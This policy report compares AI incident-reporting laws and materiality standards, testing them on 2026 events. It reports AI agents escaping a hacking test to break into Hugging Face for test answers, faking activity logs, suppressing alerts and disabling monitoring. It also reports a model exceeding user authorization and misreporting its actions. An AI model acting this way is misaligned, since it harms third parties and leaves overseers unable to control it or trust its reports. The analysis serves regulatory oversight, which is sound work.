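The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay".

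A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't specify a number of deaths or an amount in euros, so a provider has to judge what "serious" means. It bases that judgment on the harm to victims rather than on its own finances.

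A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign it have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and it must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then update unresolved cases at least every four weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

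The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, contrasted its public disclosures with the private ones the EU requires, according to Mint's *California enacts AI safety law targeting tech giants*. This difference applies to safety frameworks but not to individual incidents, which developers also report confidentially in California.

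### What starts each clock

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1.05 of Form 8-K | The company determines that a cyber incident is material | Four business days | The public |
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | The developer determines that one has occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
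| EU code of practice | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement | Two to 15 days | The AI Office and national authorities |

California's SB 53 does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer receives convincing but incomplete evidence that it lost control of a model and the model seriously injured a hospital patient. Its investigators confirm this on Thursday, March 11. New York's deadline is March 4, because the early evidence already supports a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The EU code's deadline is March 16. California's deadline is March 16 if receiving the evidence counts as discovery, but March 26 if only confirmation does. If the event were also a cyber incident that a listed company found material on March 11,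 the company's Form 8-K would be due on March 17.

All of these deadlines start only when the developer notices an incident. OpenAI learned that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. A short deadline does not help much if a company monitors its models poorly, and none of the deadlines penalizes a company for finding out late.

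### Near misses and test results

The next table applies the laws to some invented events.

| Event | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control but causes no harm | No report, unless it deceived the developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report, unless it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days |
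| A model causes $900 million of property damage and hurts nobody | No report | Report within 15 days |
| A model evades monitoring in a test designed to see if it will | No incident report | No incident report |
| A test finds that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | No incident report | No incident report |

Governments and the public can still learn about test results in other ways. In the United States, large developers summarize the results when they release a model. Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The timing of these documents depends on a product's release or a fixed schedule, so an alarming result doesn't by itself set a reporting deadline.

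The laws also treat uncertainty about the damage differently. Suppose a model carries out a cyberattack on its own, and early estimates of the property damage range from $200 million to $3 billion. A California developer could reasonably say that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident. In New York, it would have to report once the evidence supported a reasonable belief that the damage exceeded $1 billion. Under the EU code, even $200 million would almost certainly be serious enough to report. The SEC's known trends test is more demanding here than either state law, because managers who cannot judge whether a known event will occur must still consider its effect.

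### What developers have reported so far

Nobody outside California's government appears to know how many incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027. New York's is due a year later.

The available evidence suggests few incident reports, if any, have been made under SB 53. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law. She also said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

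In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told the attorney general's investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about only a third of the incidents, and the reporting law had not led it to disclose the rest.

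This is nearly the opposite of what happened under Item 1.05, where companies reported many incidents they had not found material. The incentives differ because a listed company that wrongly stays silent risks penalties and shareholder lawsuits, and has no fixed threshold to cite in its defense. A developer whose accident falls below SB 53's thresholds can cite the law to justify not reporting it.

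### What is material to a consumer

In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC applies a third version of materiality when it polices deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and material if it is likely to affect which product they choose or how they use it. The agency presumes that express claims and information about significant health or safety concerns are material.

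This standard can cover accidents too small for SB 53 to cover. If a company advertises that its agents never act without permission and one deletes a customer's files, the claim may be deceptive even if the loss is only a few hundred dollars. The standard works less well for dangers to people other than the customer. Someone choosing a chatbot to plan meals may not care whether an unreleased model once attacked another company.

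California is already using its own consumer law in this way. Its suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the attorney general says the company "misled the public" about its testing (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state can therefore sue over an incident that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. It wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants and an order to change how OpenAI operates, which would probably matter more than the money. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

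### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, as Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) noted in September. Congress has considered national safety rules and limits on state rules but has enacted neither. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

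The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) described Congress as deadlocked in August. OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become the national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and expects an opportunity in early 2027, when a new Congress begins. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

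California and New York prepared for a federal law by allowing a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, provided the state has designated the federal standard as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the reports.

### Are fixed triggers better?

Fixed triggers have a clear advantage when an accident has no precedent. A developer that learns a model it has lost control of has injured someone can report it the same day, without estimating lawsuits, lost customers or the effect on its share price. A fixed trigger also applies equally to a private start-up and a company worth trillions, although the same accident might be material to investors in only one of them.

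Governments can also use the reports as evidence. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, and that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing information about the risks. The argument is sound in principle, but a law that almost never triggers a report produces little evidence. The same reasoning supports reporting near misses, which are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

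The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, had objected that SB 53 would make companies spend time on "hypothetical risks" at the expense of demonstrable harms. The law's incident-reporting rules turned out to have nearly the opposite weakness, because they require so much demonstrable harm that they did not cover the first well-known attack by runaway agents.

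The legislature expected parts of the law to become outdated, so it told the Department of Technology to review three definitions every year. These determine only which models and developers the law covers. The definition of a critical safety incident is not among them, so the governor had to address it separately. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI had already asked the state to extend the law to models in training and testing, and to conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Because of the word "could", that wording might include some near misses.

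The governor's expert panel recommended in November that California widen incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A general standard like materiality has no list to update, so it would not have needed this amendment. But its flexibility lets a company argue that a new kind of accident is immaterial, which a well-written list would prevent.

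Confidentiality is the main drawback for investors, because a report that stays in a government file adds nothing to the total mix of information. Even the annual summaries will leave out company names, so an investor could learn that developers had reported six incidents without knowing whether one company was responsible for all six. Still, a developer can be more candid with an emergency agency than with the public, and publishing details of a weakness might help attackers.

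The reports could still help the SEC. California may share them with the federal government, and New York may share them with other government bodies. SEC staff could then compare them with companies' filings, as they did in the 1990s with the Environmental Protection Agency's Superfund lists. A developer that had reported a loss of control to California would find it hard to claim later that its managers did not know about it when they wrote their MD&A.

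## Possible definitions of material AI safety information, tested on events of 2026

Neither US securities law nor the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union define "material AI safety information". A regulator could adapt any of five existing approaches to define it, but they lead to very different results when applied to three events at OpenAI and Anthropic between July and September 2026.

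### Five candidate definitions

- Company impact test: a developer must disclose a danger if its probability, weighed together with its effect on the company's value, would make it important to a reasonable investor.
- Reasonably likely test: a developer must disclose a known safety problem if its managers cannot dismiss the harm as remote and the harm would be reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's finances.
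- Year 2000 test: a developer must disclose a hazard until it has finished assessing it and can rule out a material effect on its business even if its safeguards fail.
- Fixed list: a developer must report any event on a published list, whatever the event costs the company.
- Public importance test: a developer must disclose information that a regulator or member of the public would probably consider important in judging a danger, whoever would bear the harm.

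The wording of all five tests is simplified for this comparison. The company impact test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic*, and the reasonably likely test comes from the SEC's rules on MD&A. Listed AI companies already have to apply both. The SEC used the Year 2000 test only for the computer bug, and its extension to AI is this report's own. The public importance test is also this report's own, though it borrows from the EU's concept of double materiality.

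Most published proposals, including those from OpenAI and Governor Newsom, would widen the fixed list in California's SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, so the state would not have relied entirely on developers to report their own problems.

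### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, except the date of Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, which comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

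| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server | OpenAI's incident responders and, the next day, the maker of the server's software |
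| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown party | The public and law enforcement |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents | Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

The agents had access to five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or on its products.

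After a group of states sent OpenAI a joint letter, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California served its own subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

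Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total only $400,000, but the court could count the violations differently.

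### The shelved model and the changed rating

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorized and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports one improvement, that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI therefore had to weigh persistence, which customers want, against the risk of unauthorized actions.

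Anthropic changed its own assessment of the risk from its models during 2026. In its February risk report, it rated the risk that its models would sabotage important work as "very low but not negligible". In an April document, it still rated misalignment risk as very low, but higher than before. In the August report, it raised the rating to "low". That report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content.

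METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had already questioned another of Anthropic's ratings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, which covers the danger that models could advance science and technology faster than society can manage. Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" too. METR had seen some unpublished material and still did not think the report adequately supported that rating, though it did not find that the risk was high.

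### Applying the definitions

The table treats both companies as if their shares had been listed at the time, and uses SB 53 for the fixed list.

| Definition | Break-in at Hugging Face | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's change of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company impact test | Unclear. Direct costs were probably small, but a court order could be expensive. | Probably yes. A major product would not launch as planned. | Probably no. A small probability became somewhat less small. |
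| Reasonably likely test | Unclear in July, stronger by November. The event was known, but its financial effect was not. | Probably yes. Managers knew of the decision and could estimate the lost sales. | Probably no. Managers would call a "low" risk remote. |
| Year 2000 test | Yes, even before it happened. OpenAI could not rule out serious harm if its test environment failed. | Yes. Tests had found a problem that OpenAI had not yet solved. | Yes, in February as well as August. Neither rating rules the risk out. |
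| Fixed list | No, according to the state. | No. Withholding a model is not an incident. | No. A new assessment is not an incident. |
| Public importance test | Yes. Outsiders were the victims, and several states demanded information. | Probably yes. Similar models might have the same fault. | Yes. The developer itself now saw more danger. |

Both investor tests work best for the shelved model, even though withholding it protected customers from its faults. They work less well for the break-in, which harmed another company. For example, if a hypothetical company is worth $900 billion and the launch would have added $20 billion, cancelling it would reduce the company's value by 2.2%. A break-in that costs $300 million to clean up would reduce it by only 0.03%. A 5% chance of a court order that cuts the company's value by a tenth would add an expected loss of $4.5 billion, or 0.5%. Nearly all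 of the break-in's importance to investors would therefore depend on how regulators and courts responded.

The fixed list gives the clearest answers, but applying it still takes some judgement. After a state official had judged the break-in to be below SB 53's threshold, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. That might fit the law's item on deception, since the law exempts tests designed to provoke deception and this was a test of hacking. The state could therefore reasonably have reconsidered, and its answer would have depended on whether the deception showed a "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

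OpenAI's proposal to add conduct that could bypass another company's security would probably put the break-in on the list, but not the other two events. A legislature could add those two by listing "a decision to withhold a model because of safety tests" and "a higher risk rating". Developers could avoid the second item by not publishing ratings, since no law requires the kind that Anthropic publishes.

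The Year 2000 test has the opposite weakness, because it covers everything. In 1998 a company could expect to be done with the problem after January 2000, but a developer that trains a new model every few months never finishes checking its systems. Every leading developer would have to disclose the same hazards in every report, and investors would soon skip the passage. The SEC avoided some of this problem in 1998 by requiring companies to describe specific things, including their contingency plans and worst-case scenarios. A developer could similarly describe what would happen if its test environment failed and how quickly it would notice. OpenAI's investors would have learned more from such a description in June than from a warning that AI can be dangerous.

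The public importance test gives the most sensible results for these three events, but it would be hard to enforce because a developer that disclosed nothing could always argue that an ordinary member of the public would not have cared. One solution, also this report's own, is to use a fixed list for urgent reports and the public importance test for periodic ones. A company would then have a definite duty to report an attack within days, and a broader duty to explain important test results and changes in its assessments every few months.

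California already has part of such a system, because large developers must send the state confidential summaries about catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic's August rating covered a model it used only internally, so the change may well have belonged in a summary. But Anthropic noted in its February report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, not as SB 53 defines it. State officials therefore can't assume that a published rating and a confidential summary measure the same thing.

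### Why investor materiality understates public risk

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. If a developer worth $900 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $10 billion for the public but at most $0.9 billion for shareholders. An investor could reasonably ignore an expected loss of 0.1% of the company's value, since many share prices move ten times as much on an ordinary day.

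The table repeats the calculation for accidents of different sizes, each with a 0.1% probability. It assumes that the company would have to pay for all the harm, up to the limit of what it could afford. In practice the company might pay much less, which would widen the gap.

| Total harm | Expected public loss | Shareholders' maximum expected loss | Shareholders' loss as a share of the public's |
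|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 100% |
| $900 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.9 billion | 9% |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $0.9 billion | 0.9% |

Nobody knows the probability of such an accident, but the last column does not depend on it. Shareholders would bear at most 9% of the expected harm from the $10 trillion accident whether its chance were 1% or 0.001%. Better probability estimates would therefore not fix the company impact test for very large accidents.

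The gap also affects which precautions look worthwhile. Suppose the company could halve the 0.1% chance by spending $1 billion on safeguards. The public would gain an expected $5 billion, but shareholders would gain only $0.45 billion and pay the full cost. A purely financial investor would prefer the company not to buy the safeguards, and would have little reason to ask whether it had.

Anthropic has not assigned probabilities to its ratings. If "very low" meant 0.01% and "low" meant 0.1%, the change would add $9 billion to the public's expected loss from a $10 trillion accident. It would add $810 million, or 0.09% of the company's value, to the expected loss of shareholders in a $900 billion company.

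Investors who own shares in every company have more at stake. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the whole stock market, and $4 trillion of the $10 trillion falls on other listed companies. The fund would lose $9 billion on the developer and $40 billion on its other shares, so its expected loss at a 0.1% probability would be $49 million instead of $9 million. This is a good reason for index funds to ask about AI safety. But under *Basic*, a developer would weigh the event against its own activity and leave out the $40 billion.

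### Would regulators drown in trivial reports?

If a developer had to report every small unrequested action by its agents, the serious incidents could be hard to find among the minor ones. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is a good argument against an unlimited duty, but the numbers known so far are manageable. A state agency could read 80 reports from OpenAI. Comparing companies would be harder, because one might count each escaped agent and another might count each test.

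OpenAI has suggested a way to sort incidents, though not for this purpose. In an update to its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) distinguished the break-in at Hugging Face, which compromised a whole platform, from cases where agents used exposed passwords to enter individual accounts. It also described agents using public websites without compromising anything. A law could require immediate reports of platform break-ins, quarterly totals of account break-ins, and no reports of ordinary website use.

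### Would companies stop looking?

A developer may prefer not to investigate if bad findings lead to reports and reports lead to lawsuits. OpenAI has some reason to think this way, because it published long accounts of what went wrong and California then used some of the findings against it. The complaint mentions OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

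The Year 2000 test works better here than the others because it requires companies to disclose that an assessment is unfinished. A developer that had never tested whether its agents could escape would have to tell investors so. In 1998 Congress also gave companies some protection for their Year 2000 statements, and it could do the same for prompt reports about AI. But the 1998 law did not limit enforcement by government agencies, so similar protection would not have stopped California's suit. A law that did stop such suits would encourage candor, but it would also let careless companies avoid penalties by confessing.

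Independent investigators could reduce the problem. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the incident. According to Fortune (2026), they published 91 pages on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. But they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded, and their review covered at most 18 days. California's attorney general says OpenAI has still not answered detailed questions about other incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records and interview staff. If a company were determined to learn as little as possible, a legal right to that access would matter more than the exact definition of materiality.

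### When should the clock start?

Most reporting deadlines start when a company reaches its own conclusion about what happened. The table applies three existing time limits to the Hugging Face case, assuming the event was reportable.

| Date the clock starts | 72 hours | Four business days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
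| July 5, when staff found agents in control of a server | July 8 | July 9 | July 20 |
| July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | July 23 | July 24 | August 4 |

OpenAI told the public on July 21, which would have met every deadline counted from its own conclusion but was 24 days after the June alert. If the deadline had been counted from July 5, a report within 72 hours or four business days would have reached a regulator before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

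An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. On July 5 OpenAI knew about a problem on its own server, but nobody knew that Hugging Face would be the target. Still, a regulator could have asked why OpenAI was ready to restart its hacking tests on July 7. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

New York's "reasonable belief" trigger helps when managers delay a formal decision, but it helps less when staff misjudge an alert, as they did on June 27. A stricter rule could start the reporting period when a model gains access that nobody gave it, whether or not the company thinks the incident is serious. This would produce more false alarms, so the first report would have to be short and easy to withdraw.

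SB 53 also requires the state to set up a way for members of the public to report incidents, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Hugging Face could have used such a channel on July 16, when it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

Better monitoring may help more than any deadline. In another incident, on September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, and OpenAI announced the incident on September 25, according to Mint.

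### Would disclosure help attackers?

A detailed report could show criminals how to repeat an attack. The Hugging Face case suggests that companies can manage this risk by releasing information in stages. OpenAI privately told the maker of the server's software about the weakness in it on July 6. Hugging Face announced the attack in general terms after containing it, and OpenAI published its technical account only in late August. A regulator could have received a short warning at any point without learning the method.

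Disclosure is more dangerous while a safeguard is still broken. The commentary on Anthropic's August report mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic had known about the gap and announced it before closing it, people could have exploited it. This is a reason to allow a delay until the repair, with a time limit and a confidential report in the meantime, but not to keep the gap secret afterwards. Disclosing the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra raises even less concern, since an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that an unreleased model exceeds its instructions.

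### Can a rating be material if it rests on judgement?

The difference between "very low" and "low" is partly a matter of opinion, and a rule that makes companies disclose opinions may encourage them to choose reassuring ones. A rule based on label changes would also be easy to avoid. Anthropic's April assessment recorded a higher risk than before but kept the label "very low", so only the August change would have counted. A company with three broad categories would have to report fewer changes than one with ten.

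The evidence behind a rating can also weaken while the rating stays the same. In August, when assessing its unreleased Model 2, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", as quoted by Axios. Its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities. That disclosure is arguably more useful than the rating, because those tests were one of Anthropic's main ways of assessing its models.

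Since 2021 the SEC has explicitly required companies to explain their critical accounting estimates, partly so that investors can understand how uncertain they are. An AI developer could do the same for what this report calls a critical safety estimate. The developer would report the evidence for its rating, what had changed since the last one, and which assumption would change the rating if it proved wrong. METR could then dispute a particular step, as it did in May, and readers could judge the disagreement.

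The rule would also have to specify which risk the company is rating. In its February report, Anthropic distinguished two risks. One is the risk its own systems add to what other developers' systems already cause, and the other is the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. If five companies each sold an equally dangerous model, each could truthfully describe the risk it added as low.
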